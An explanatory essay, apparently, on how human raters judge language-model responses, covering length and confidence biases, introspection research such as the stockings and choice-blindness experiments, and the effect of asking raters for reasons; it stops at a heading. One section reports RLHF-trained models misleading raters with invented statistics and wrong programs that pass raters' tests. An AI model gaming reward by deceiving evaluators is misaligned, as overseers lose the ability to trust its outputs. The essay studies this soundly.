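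The preference for verbosity depended on the task. It was 0.20 for songwriting and 0.16 for CVs and cover letters, but -0.03 for professional emails, where people preferred concise answers. A rater who took length alone as a sign of quality would prefer longer emails too. In a second dataset, where experts and other raters judged the same pairs, experts preferred verbose responses only slightly less (0.30 and 0.32 in two samples) than the others did (0.37 in both).

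*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression of the same form as the one above to Chatbot Arena choices, and includes errors along with 26 other properties of the responses. All else being equal, people chose the response with fewer severe errors 62.9% of the time. The figure was 52.5% for moderate errors and 49.0%, about an even split, for minor ones. The 62.9% corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.53, a weaker preference for correctness than in the invented example.

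People may care even more about errors than this suggests. GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model, marked the errors, and the authors agreed with 85.1% of those they checked. Mistakes in the marking would shrink the estimated effect of errors, as would the fitting method, which assumes in advance that most effects are small. Length was among the three most preferred properties for several kinds of request, including requests for advice and factual questions, while admitting limits was among the least preferred for almost every kind.

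The largest and most recent analysis found that length did not improve a model's odds of winning. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, from June 2026, draws on about 50,000 votes by members of the public in Britain and the United States, who talked with two anonymous models and said which was better. Language models scored the conversations for various qualities. Prolific then estimated how a difference of one standard deviation in each quality changed the odds of winning, controlling for how good the two models were overall.

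An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect. Length had an odds ratio of 0.96, so the longer of two otherwise equal responses would win about 49% of the time. A response with more flattery and excessive agreement would win about 53% of the time (odds ratio 1.12), and one that better helped the user achieve their goal would win about 56% of the time (1.28). A response whose confidence better matched the evidence had an odds ratio of 0.91, so people slightly favoured unjustified certainty.

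Raters may have favored length on Chatbot Arena but not in Prolific's study partly because Prolific's study had newer models, longer conversations and a different group of people. The method also matters, because Prolific's analysis credits a long answer that helps the user under goal achievement rather than length. The scores may be flawed too, because a language model assigns them after reading the whole conversation, and the user's replies may reveal how pleased the user was. Prolific also sells access to the kind of people it studied, so it has an interest in finding that they judge well.

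Even with all these qualities measured, Prolific could predict only about 66% of choices, compared with 50% by guessing. Different statistical methods, and a language model that read both responses, did little better. Most of the failures were close calls. The remaining choices may depend on something nobody has measured, or the same people might choose differently if asked again. Prolific has not yet run the repeat study that would distinguish these explanations. Until someone does, the coefficients can't fully explain why people chose as they did.

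### Errors that survive checking

Raters can approve wrong answers without relying on length or tone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether outputs from a model were correct, using outputs from before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the first task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena choices.

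Training raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. Raters also approved many more of the wrong outputs, as the last two columns show.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before (%) | Wrong outputs approved after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
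| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

These raters weren't careless. They earned more for correct judgments, and they worked as hard on the trained model's outputs as on the others. They used the full three minutes they had for each question. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words, which is too long to read properly in that time, so they had to rely on the model's argument and whatever parts of the text they could find.

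After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One rater approved a false argument that included made-up statistics, commenting, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." A coder would probably record that comment as treating a surface feature as proof, since the rater didn't check the statistics. But she had looked at what the model presented as evidence and believed it.

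The programming task shows more clearly that raters checked the work, but not well enough. They could run the programs, and in a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding the model during training for passing the two simplest tests. The trained model produced wrong programs that passed the raters' tests, which it had never seen. In one example, a wrong program passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. A program from an earlier version of the model passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the raters' tests.

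The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but they still made more mistakes. A rationale such as "I ran three tests and it passed" would be true and would count as evidence of checking. Telling that rater to ignore style would not help, because she needs harder tests. When the researchers instead trained the models on true correctness, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

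### What raters write and what predicts their choices

Raters' written reasons refer to real differences between the responses. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to find differences between responses without choosing them in advance. The method represents the meaning of each response in a pair as a list of numbers, subtracts one list from the other, and learns 32 recurring kinds of difference. On average, about four apply to a given pair. A language model then describes each kind, for example as "uses emojis" or "offers anecdotes instead of advice".

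For 5,000 pairs from the Community Alignment dataset, another language model compared these descriptions with the raters' written reasons, which the method had not used. It matched 60.4% of the reasons to at least one difference present in the pair, and 33.3% to at least one of four randomly chosen differences that were absent. The 27-point gap shows that many raters described something specific about the responses they saw. The high rate for absent differences suggests that many reasons were also general enough to fit almost any pair.

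A rater's stated reason can match a real difference between the responses without having decided her choice. If one response uses bullet points and the other doesn't, a rater can truthfully mention the bullet points even if she chose the response for its advice. To test whether the reason decided the choice, a researcher would have to check whether raters who mention bullet points are also the ones whose choices depend on them.

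In its analysis, Prolific showed a language model people's choices, had the model explain them, and turned the explanations into features such as "names its sources". The company then scored the responses for these features without revealing which had won. Adding the scores made predictions 1.4 points worse. The explanations had seemed convincing because the model had already seen which response won.

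For each of four qualities, the table shows how often rationales mention it and how it relates to choices. The percentages in the middle column come from the HelpSteer datasets.

| Quality | Rationales that mention it | Relation to choices or scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 49.4% (keywords, HelpSteer3) | Fewer severe errors: chosen 62.9% of the time (Li and colleagues) |
| Length | 31.2% (keywords, HelpSteer3) | Strength of 0.16 (Findeis and colleagues); odds ratio of 0.96 (Prolific) |
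| Complexity | 0.6% or 17.1% (keywords, HelpSteer2) | Correlation of 0.53 (Hosking and colleagues); added jargon chosen 20.9% of the time (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |
| Assertiveness | 0.3% (AI coder, HelpSteer2) | Correlation of 0.68 (Hosking and colleagues) |

Raters may seldom mention a feature that affects their choices. Wang and colleagues found words about complexity in only 0.6% of HelpSteer2 rationales and suggested that complexity barely affects people's choices. Their later count was much higher, but even an accurate count of 0.6% would show only that raters seldom mention complexity.

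Other studies do find a relation between complexity and choices. *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* reports regressions on three sets of preference data, using pairs of responses with similar meanings. More complex vocabulary was associated with 26.9% and 45.9% higher odds of being chosen in two of the sets. More authoritative language was associated with 11.1% lower odds in one set. The regressions didn't include correctness, so the complex responses may have been better informed.

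The evidence on jargon suggests that complexity has two opposite effects. Difficult words can accompany expertise, which people value, but they can also make an answer harder to read, which people dislike. A rater might feel both effects without mentioning them. Responses in HelpSteer2 may also have differed too little in complexity for it to have much influence there, even if it matters elsewhere. We can't tell from the rationales alone whether either explanation is correct.

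### When a surface feature is a sensible guide

Long and confident answers are often better. If confident answers are usually right, a rater who cannot check them is sensible to prefer the more confident one. A preference for a surface feature such as length or confidence therefore does not prove that raters use it instead of checking. Raters missing more errors in longer or more confident answers would prove this, provided the errors were no rarer or harder to find.

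Assertiveness comes closest to meeting that standard, because Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers mark errors. A hidden instruction set the tone of each text, so confident texts were no more likely to be true, but the crowdworkers still marked fewer errors in them. This is one experiment with 2023 models and hurried workers, and repeating it with identical errors in both tones would be much more convincing.

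Other evidence on confidence shows only what people prefer. Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting a question lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. People may have been fooled by confidence, or they may just have wanted an answer. In PRISM, where people discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, asserting definite opinions lowered the chance by 8 percentage points. Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so neither result can show whether confidence makes people miss errors.

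The evidence on length shows only that raters prefer longer answers, and not consistently. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length until repetition became a problem, as one would expect if raters want information and dislike padding. None of these studies tested whether raters miss the same error more often in a longer answer. They might, since a longer answer gives them more to check in the same time, but that would be a failure of time or attention and wouldn't require them to believe that long answers are true.

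A preference for lists looks more like a matter of taste. Most raters in Community Alignment chose bullet points over paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. A developer could reasonably give each group the layout it likes if the content is equally sound.

Fluency is the hardest feature to assess because language models rarely write badly enough for it to vary. Hosking and colleagues found grammar or spelling errors in about 1% of texts and left fluency out of their main experiment. When both responses are fluent, fluency can't explain why a rater prefers one. The more consistent arguments in the study by Wen and colleagues come closest to showing that fluent writing hides errors, but they involve logic and evidence as well as fluency. A researcher could test this directly by adding grammar mistakes to a wrong answer, without changing its claims, and checking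 whether more raters notice the error.

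## Whether raters know why they chose

If raters knew what decided their labels, researchers could ask them instead of running experiments on tone and length. Hosking and colleagues doubted this would work, saying that introspection won't fully reveal raters' biases. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s over how well people know their own reasons, and their arguments apply to a rater who explains a choice by writing "it was more accurate".

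### The stockings experiment

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the best-known case against relying on people's own explanations. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked why, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

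Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people work out what would plausibly cause a judgment like theirs and report that, rather than remembering what did cause it. Someone who enjoyed a party says she liked the people there, because that is why people generally enjoy parties. She may well be right, but a stranger could have given the same answer.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea. Women read a long application for a job as a crisis counsellor, in which five details varied, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities, then reported how much each detail had influenced each judgment. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would influence their own judgments. The table shows how closely the readers' reports correlated with the true effects and with the outsiders'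 guesses, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | -0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had influenced their judgment of intelligence, but the outsiders guessed it just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three judgments, the readers' reports were much closer to the outsiders' guesses than to the actual influences. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. However, each correlation compares only five averages, and averages can't show what an individual reader knew about herself.

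People can also mistake an effect of their preference for its cause. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched a teacher with a European accent answer questions, either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the warm version found his accent attractive, and most of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. The second group said the accent had made them dislike him, when in fact they found it irritating because they disliked him. Similarly, a rater might like a response for its tone, judge it accurate because she likes it, and then give its accuracy as her reason for liking it.

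Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They expected people to be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and when there are few other plausible causes. Preference labelling seldom meets the last condition, because most pairs of responses differ in several ways that could explain a choice.

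### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that people can report what they were attending to. On their account, this information stays briefly in short-term memory, so people can say it aloud at the time or report it soon afterwards. If people never attended to something, or have forgotten it, they can only infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who could tell from patterns whether he was about to win a game. He said he didn't know how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, and when the experimenters pressed him, he gave an incorrect description.

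Ericsson and Simon argue that the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed mostly asked people to make inferences. One question was why a person had taken more electric shocks than average, which people could easily answer from general knowledge. People also couldn't remember why they had behaved differently from another experimental group, because they had never made that comparison. Ericsson and Simon add that researchers often asked too late, although Nisbett and Wilson say most of the questions came within seconds or minutes.

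Asking people right away doesn't guarantee true answers, however. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students mental arithmetic, anagrams, choices between gambles, and visual puzzles. When students described their thoughts immediately after each problem, the researchers found substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four tasks. They compared these descriptions with what students said while thinking aloud, an imperfect standard because thinking aloud changed accuracy in two of the tasks. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, point out that explaining one's thinking to somebody else differs from thinking aloud and often improves performance.

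The 1980 paper also gives a way to judge how far to trust a report. A person who says only that she used intermediate goals to solve a problem could say so without remembering any. If she immediately names the goals, and they fit the other evidence about how she solved it, she probably remembers them. By this standard, "I checked the facts" is weak evidence of how a rater chose. "I took 20% off 96 and got 76.80" is much stronger, although the rater might have done the calculation only when writing her reason.

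Reports are also better evidence for what they contain than for what they leave out. A rater may compare the lengths of two responses and not mention it. This is another reason not to treat rare mentions of a surface feature as evidence that it had little influence.

### Were the shoppers wrong?

The shoppers may have described their decisions better than Nisbett and Wilson thought. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) takes up an objection that Smith and Miller made in 1978. Shoppers tended to look at the stockings from left to right. If they compared each pair with the one before and preferred the new pair unless it was worse, they would choose the rightmost pair while thinking only about quality.

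This rule would make everyone choose the rightmost pair if applied strictly, but a looser version fits the result well. If shoppers keep whichever pair seems better each time, and identical stockings are equally likely to win each comparison, half the shoppers will choose the rightmost pair because it has to win only one comparison. One in eight will choose the leftmost pair, which has to win three in a row. This produces a four-to-one ratio without any shopper having a preference about position.

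This shows that "quality" could have been an honest description of how the shoppers decided, though it doesn't prove that they decided this way. They were looking for differences in quality, even though the differences were imaginary. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the experiment, makes a related distinction between a decision process and its psychological causes. Someone can know how she decided without knowing what caused her to choose one option over another.

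Newell and Shanks also reject the claim that observers can explain people's judgments as well as the people themselves, citing later experiments in which people did better than observers. They argue that the way researchers ask makes a large difference. In one experiment they describe, people learned to make predictions from several clues and, after every prediction, rated how much they had relied on each clue. These ratings correlated strongly with how much each clue influenced their predictions.

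In another study, doctors looked at 12 charts showing how they and 11 colleagues had weighed information about patients when prescribing drugs. Each doctor picked the three charts that seemed closest to their own approach. Ten months after making the decisions, the doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing, so they had some but limited knowledge of how they had decided. Several other researchers strongly disagreed with Newell and Shanks's review, so it hasn't settled the matter.

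### What "it was more accurate" could mean

Suppose the rater of the jacket answers chooses A, which gives the wrong price, and writes "it was more accurate". If she did the sum and made a mistake, she had a particular claim in mind and should be able to report it. If asked which claim she meant, she would probably mention the 96 dollars and explain how she got it.

If she didn't do the sum, her reason may still be honest. She was looking for accuracy, just as the shoppers were looking for quality, and she chose A because it seemed accurate. But her reason leaves out A's confident tone, which gave her that false impression.

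Asking her whether the tone influenced her wouldn't settle the matter, because she would have to know what she would have chosen if A had sounded less certain, and she never saw that version. Ericsson and Simon say that people can't answer such hypothetical questions from memory. Nisbett and Wilson would expect her to rely on a theory about what influences people. On either view, the researcher has to change the tone and see whether the choices change.

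A rater may have chosen response A for a reason unrelated to accuracy, such as its layout, and taken the word "accurate" in her explanation from her guidelines. Nisbett and Wilson found that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could report how they used information with at least some accuracy, but suspected that these experts were remembering rules from their training.

Nisbett and Wilson suggest a check that would also work for preference labels. Before raters see any responses, the researcher asks them how much accuracy, detail and other qualities usually influence their choices. After the session, the researcher tests whether the raters' reasons for individual labels predict those labels better than their earlier general answers do. If they don't, the rationales may contain little more than the raters' beliefs about what ought to matter.

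### Choice blindness

The stockings experiment showed that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but it couldn't identify which shoppers were influenced, because some would have chosen the same pair wherever it lay. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test the reasons individuals give.

Researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For 3 of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. After excluding two people who had seen how the trick worked, the researchers had 354 swaps. People noticed 46 (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even including those they identified afterwards.

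The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness. It occurred about equally often whether the two faces were similar or quite different. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice such a swap. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present the method as continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many researchers had cited but no research programme had carried on.

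People's reasons for the swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for faces they had really chosen. People must have invented some of these reasons. If a man chooses a blonde woman and then says that he chose her for her dark hair, he is describing the photograph in his hand. Other people gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a woman's smile when the photograph in front of them showed a solemn face. They hadn't noticed the swap, but they remembered something about the face they had chosen. Many other reasons were too general to connect with either face.

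Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that most of people's ordinary reasons are invented too, since they look so similar to the invented ones. The similarity shows that a confident, detailed reason isn't necessarily a remembered one, but it can't establish how many ordinary reasons are invented, because remembered and invented reasons could look the same.

### Swapping the responses

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied this method to preference labels. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They saw the two responses side by side and chose the better one. For 10 of the 20 pairs, they were then asked on a new page to write a reason for their choice.

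This page showed only one response, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The heading was true on six of the ten pages. The other four showed the response that the rater had rejected. The response had no A or B label, and the rater couldn't see the original pair. The page didn't accept reasons that were too short or repetitive, and it blocked copying and pasting.

Wu used language models to code the 200 reasons that raters wrote after a swap. Two models first recorded whether the rater had said the response shown was the wrong one. Criticising the response didn't count. Other models then compared each reason with both responses to see which one it described.

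| What the reason contained | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Content from the response actually chosen | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| Content from the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Nothing traceable to either | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

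Only 11 of the 50 people objected to any of the four swaps. As in the experiment with faces, the reasons people wrote when they did not object were similar to ordinary ones in length and writing time.

In one swap, the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The rater chose a response explaining that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning sky and people may have transferred its association with the Devil to Lucifer. The next page instead showed the other response, which said Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky "aside from the moon and the sun".

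The rater didn't object. In the written reason, the rater praised the response for "specific and accurate information" and cited its statement about being the brightest object after the moon and the sun. Only the rejected response contained that comparison, so the coders traced the reason to it. Nothing in the reason came from the response the rater had chosen moments earlier.

Under the codebook described earlier, this rationale would count as naming correctness but not as evidence of checking. A coder who saw only the rationale couldn't tell that it defended the response the rater had rejected. The comparison is true of Venus, but the swapped response never explains how Lucifer got the name, which was the question. The rater's praise therefore has some basis, but it can't explain why the rater preferred the other response.

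### Why raters may not have objected

A rater who doesn't object to a swap may still have noticed it. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Together with the 11 who objected, 20 of the 50 (40%) showed some awareness. The nine may have taken the swap for a fault in the website, or worried that complaining would cost them their pay. Or the questionnaire may have made them suspicious only in hindsight. Wu cites a 2025 study of pupil size that suggests some people in choice blindness experiments detect a swap without reporting it.

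Whether a rater missed the swap or noticed it and kept quiet matters a great deal for judging whether raters know their reasons, because a rater who noticed may have remembered her reason and written something else to finish the task. Wu argues that the distinction is immaterial for training, since both raters leave the same wrong label. But ordinary labelling platforms don't secretly swap responses, and these raters had made their choices before the swap, so the share who didn't object (91%) isn't an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong.

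Some of the 42 reasons that described the swapped response may also have been sincere. The raters had read both responses before choosing, so they may already have noticed the merits they described in the rejected one. Their preferences may often have been slight, since their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels just 56.1% of the time, and random choice would give about 50%. A rater who found two responses almost equally good could honestly defend either. Wu didn't ask how strongly raters preferred their choice, so the study can't show whether swaps were easier to miss when the preference was weak.

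Showing only one response probably made the swap harder to spot. Many platforms keep both responses on the screen, where a rater would be much more likely to notice a mark beside the wrong one. The 9.0% detection rate may therefore be lower than it would be in a more usual layout, although Wu points out that having to write a reason could have made people more attentive.

### How reliable the tracing is

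The coding may also contain errors. Four language models first classified the sources of the reasons, and someone then checked every case by hand and changed three. Three more models reviewed the reasons traced to the swapped response and reclassified 13. If all 13 moved out of that category, it originally contained 55 reasons and lost almost a quarter of them. The other categories had no second review. Wu still recommends having people validate a sample, which suggests that the manual check wasn't an independent coding.

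It is also unclear how often coders would trace a reason to the wrong response by accident. Two answers about Columbus might both discuss what he wanted to do, and whether an answer gives "further details" is a matter of degree. Loose matches were common in the study by Movva and colleagues, although Wu's coders had a different task.

Wu could estimate the error rate from the 300 reasons the same raters wrote on the honest pages. Coders would receive each reason with both responses, without knowing which one the rater had chosen and seen. Any reason they traced to the other response would probably be a coding error or a remark about what that response lacked. Most of the 34.5% would remain if this happened in 5% of cases, but little would remain if it happened in 25%.

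The sample is also small. Wu gives a range of about 6% to 14% for the share of swaps that raters objected to, but this treats the 200 swaps as independent, even though each person contributed four. Of the 50 people, 11 objected at least once, and the true share of people who would do so could plausibly be from 13% to 35%. Professional raters who work from detailed guidelines might behave differently.

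### How much of a rationale is traceable

If Wu's coding is accurate, 111 of the 200 reasons (55.5%) contained something traceable to one of the two responses. Of these, 69 (34.5% of all reasons) described the response the rater had chosen, and 42 described the one on the screen. Those 69 are the best evidence in the study that raters remember what they chose. The chosen response was no longer on the screen, so anything specific to it had to come from memory.

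However, a rater can remember a response without remembering why they chose it. The rater who mentioned the details about Columbus may have chosen that response for its details, or may have chosen it for its friendly tone and recalled the details because they were easier to put into words. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a great deal about what they saw and thought, but doubt that people can observe how it affected their judgment. The 34.5% is therefore compatible with both their view and Ericsson and Simon's.

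The 21.0% figure is similarly limited. It shows that raters can build a reason from the response in front of them, but not that they do so whenever they explain a choice. Without a swap, raters are looking at the response they chose, so a coder can't tell whether "it provides a clear list of steps" comes from memory or from rereading the response. A swap separates the two sources, but it may also change what raters do, because confusion could make them search their memory harder or resort to vague praise.

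If raters did behave the same way on honest pages, the results would put rough limits on the share of reasons built from the page. Without the 18 objections, 182 reasons remain, of which 38% came from memory of the chosen response and 23% from the page. The other 39% were vague, and their source is unknown, so the share built from the page could be anywhere from 23% to 62%. Hiding both responses while raters write would remove the page as a source, but the researcher would still have to change the responses to find out whether what raters remembered had decided their labels.

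## Whether asking for reasons changes the labels

Asking raters for reasons may change the labels they give, an effect called reactivity. A rater may choose a response only because she knows she will have to explain her choice. Even if she remembers her reasons exactly, they then explain a label she wouldn't otherwise have given. Experiments with web pages, jams and posters show that asking for reasons can shift judgments considerably, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

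### What a request can do

Asking raters for reasons can make them work harder. If the jacket rater knows that someone may read her reason, she may calculate the price herself instead of trusting response A, which confidently gives the wrong price.

Asking for a reason may also make the rater look for something to write. Suppose she had a vague feeling that A was wrong but couldn't say where. She may ignore that feeling and choose A because "A explains each step" is easier to write. She is as careful as before, but now gives more weight to whatever she can put into words.

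If the text box comes after the choice, a rater who chose response A may treat her reason as a defence of that choice. She might notice an error in A while rereading it for material, but she would then have to change her choice and start again. Some raters will do that, and others will defend A.

Once raters expect to be asked for reasons, these changes can also affect labels they aren't asked to explain. In the Community Alignment dataset, 72% of main-phase choices have no justification, but they are not a label-only condition, because the same people made them knowing they might be asked for one.

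Asking for reasons can also change who does the work. Raters who earn money by clicking quickly may leave for tasks without a text box. Average accuracy then rises, even though the raters who stay judge as they did before.

### Copying a passage from the page

Labels can be much better when raters are asked for evidence. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged how relevant web pages were to a search topic. In one version, workers gave only a label. In another, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support the label, or typed a fixed phrase if the text didn't help. In a third, one worker gave a label and an excerpt, and four reviewers each confirmed or changed the label. Each version covered the same 700 pages, with five people per page.

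The researchers measured accuracy against the judgments of trained assessors. These judgments seem to be a sound standard, because one of the researchers independently judged 200 of the pages and agreed with the assessors 95% of the time on whether a page was relevant. The first two rows of the table are for a single worker, with one reviewer added in the last column. The kappa reported is a version for more than two raters.

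| Measure | Label only | Label and excerpt | Excerpt and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, relevant or not | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy, three levels of relevance | 47% | 64% | 75% |
| Accuracy of five people's majority, relevant or not | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| Agreement, relevant or not (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

For the middle column, Kutlu and colleagues ignored the excerpts and used only the labels. A single worker was still right 15 percentage points more often than in the label-only task.

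Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. If single workers are right 65% of the time and a majority of five is right on 84% of pages, the five must often disagree. Kappa could then be at most about 0.43, but the reported value is 0.61. For the excerpt task, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.64, but the reported value is 0.79. The excerpt task did better on every measure, so its advantage is fairly certain, but the exact size of that advantage is not.

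### Better work or different workers

Workers may have judged more carefully because they had to find evidence, or careless workers may have avoided the task. The researchers paid five cents per page in both versions of the task, and they acknowledge that some people may have expected the excerpt version to take longer and so avoided it, abandoned it or rushed through it.

If careful workers are right 90% of the time and careless ones guess, four in five of the careless judgments would have to disappear for departures alone to raise accuracy from 65% to 80%. That is a lot, but it isn't absurd, because Kutlu and colleagues used no entry test or trick questions to keep careless workers out.

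The researchers checked whether the excerpt task had attracted more experienced workers, using the 43% of the data that remained after a later loss. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks were right 63% of the time without excerpts and 78.5% with them. For the other workers, the figures were 61.5% and 74.7%. Differences in experience therefore can't explain the gain, but differences in carelessness still might, since a careless worker can complete hundreds of tasks.

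*Why Is That Relevant?*, an earlier paper by McDonnell, Lease and colleagues on the same project, reports essentially the same pattern of results from a pilot study that paid ten cents for the excerpt task and five for the label-only task. So equal pay didn't create the difference by driving people away from the longer task. But the higher pay in the pilot might have attracted better workers, so the two studies together still don't isolate the effect of asking for excerpts.

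The result is more puzzling because experienced workers took about as long either way, averaging 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that people already look for supporting text when they judge relevance, and that the excerpt only makes this visible. That would explain the similar times, but not why experienced workers were 15 points more accurate when asked for an excerpt. Those asked may have searched for a decisive passage rather than skimming, or different people may have done the two versions of the task.

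The small difference in time also applies only after practice. Workers took much longer over their first few pages, and they took longer to speed up on the excerpt task. The 29 seconds therefore underestimate the time needed for a rater who labels ten pairs and leaves. In the 2007 study that introduced the method, highlighting words in film reviews doubled the time people took.

### Why an excerpt differs from a written reason

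A rater who must copy a sentence from the text can't just write "it was more accurate", and software can check that the sentence appears there. Coming up with a plausible excerpt to support a random label may take as much effort as doing the task honestly. A free-text box lacks these safeguards, so it may not produce the same gain.

The evidence on free text is less encouraging. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2017 study of image labelling in which workers justified their labels in their own words when they disagreed with others. The justifications alone didn't increase accuracy. In a 2016 study of a language task, workers justified their answers, then reconsidered them after seeing an argument for the opposite answer. Accuracy generally improved, but the procedure was so expensive that spending the same budget on more labels gave better results.

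An excerpt can show that a page is relevant, but not that it contains nothing relevant. Workers who judged a page irrelevant often copied something that summed it up, and some wrote "N/A". The same problem would arise with language model responses, because no quotation can show that a response is free of errors. A rater who has to quote from the response she prefers will probably pick an attractive sentence, which may not be what decided her choice.

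Kutlu and colleagues considered not requiring workers to supply an excerpt for pages they judged irrelevant. They kept the requirement because workers might otherwise have chosen "not relevant" to save effort. A preference task that requires a reason for every choice except a tie would create the same temptation, so a rise in ties would not be evidence about the responses.

### Letting a second person review the label

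In the third version of the task, reviewers saw the first worker's label and excerpt under the name "Tom". In one case, Tom had labeled a page about dogs needing new homes "Definitely Not Relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but the excerpt he copied was an invitation to view the adoption fees. The reviewer pointed out that the excerpt showed why the page was useful, and changed the label.

The first worker labeled 78% of pages correctly. The four reviewers corrected another 18%, or about four errors out of five, without spoiling any correct label, which raised accuracy to 96%. With a single reviewer, accuracy was 85%, so a developer who pays for only one review shouldn't expect to catch as many errors.

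Reviewers also had to explain in their own words why they agreed or disagreed with Tom, so the improvement could come from seeing an excerpt, writing a reason, or having more people judge the page. The high agreement among reviewers is also less impressive than it looks, because they had all seen the same label before judging.

Reading someone else's reasons is also risky, because a reviewer who reads a fluent defence of response A may come to agree with it. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that people's ratings of how plausible an answer is shift after they read a rationale written by a language model. An excerpt such as "definitely cost 96 dollars" is safer because it gives the reviewer a claim to test without an argument for believing it.

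### Jam and university courses

Psychologists have found that giving reasons can harm judgments of taste. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' ratings of five strawberry jams with experts' ratings. After tasting the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. All of them then rated the jams.

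The jam ratings of students who had written about their university subject correlated with the experts' at 0.55, compared with 0.11 for students who had written about the jams. At those correlations, the first group would put about seven in ten pairs of jams in the same order as the experts, and the second group little more than half. Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people think of features that are easy to name and base their preferences on those, even if other features had shaped their first reaction.

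In a second study, 243 students chose among university courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with the ratings of students who had taken the courses, which the study treated as expert opinion. Evaluating every attribute also made the students' judgments more moderate, so they distinguished less between courses. Preference tasks that ask about relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety before asking which response is better overall could have the same effect, so these questions might themselves cause a rise in ties.

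Newell and Shanks doubt that the jam study shows that thinking harms decisions. In the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, they note that the students' ratings closely matched their written reasons. The students could therefore say what their ratings were based on, even though those ratings differed from the experts'. The students may also have tried to make their ratings and reasons agree because they expected someone to check.

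Delay is also a plausible part of the explanation. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have confused the jams or forgotten some of the taste, and fallen back on features that were easy to recall. In an early version, five people explained each jam right after tasting it, and their ratings were closer to the experts', though five people are too few to support a conclusion. A rater who can still see both responses would have less of this trouble than the students did.

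Agreement with experts is also a debatable standard, since a student who enjoys a jam that professional tasters dislike hasn't made a mistake.

### Posters that people took home

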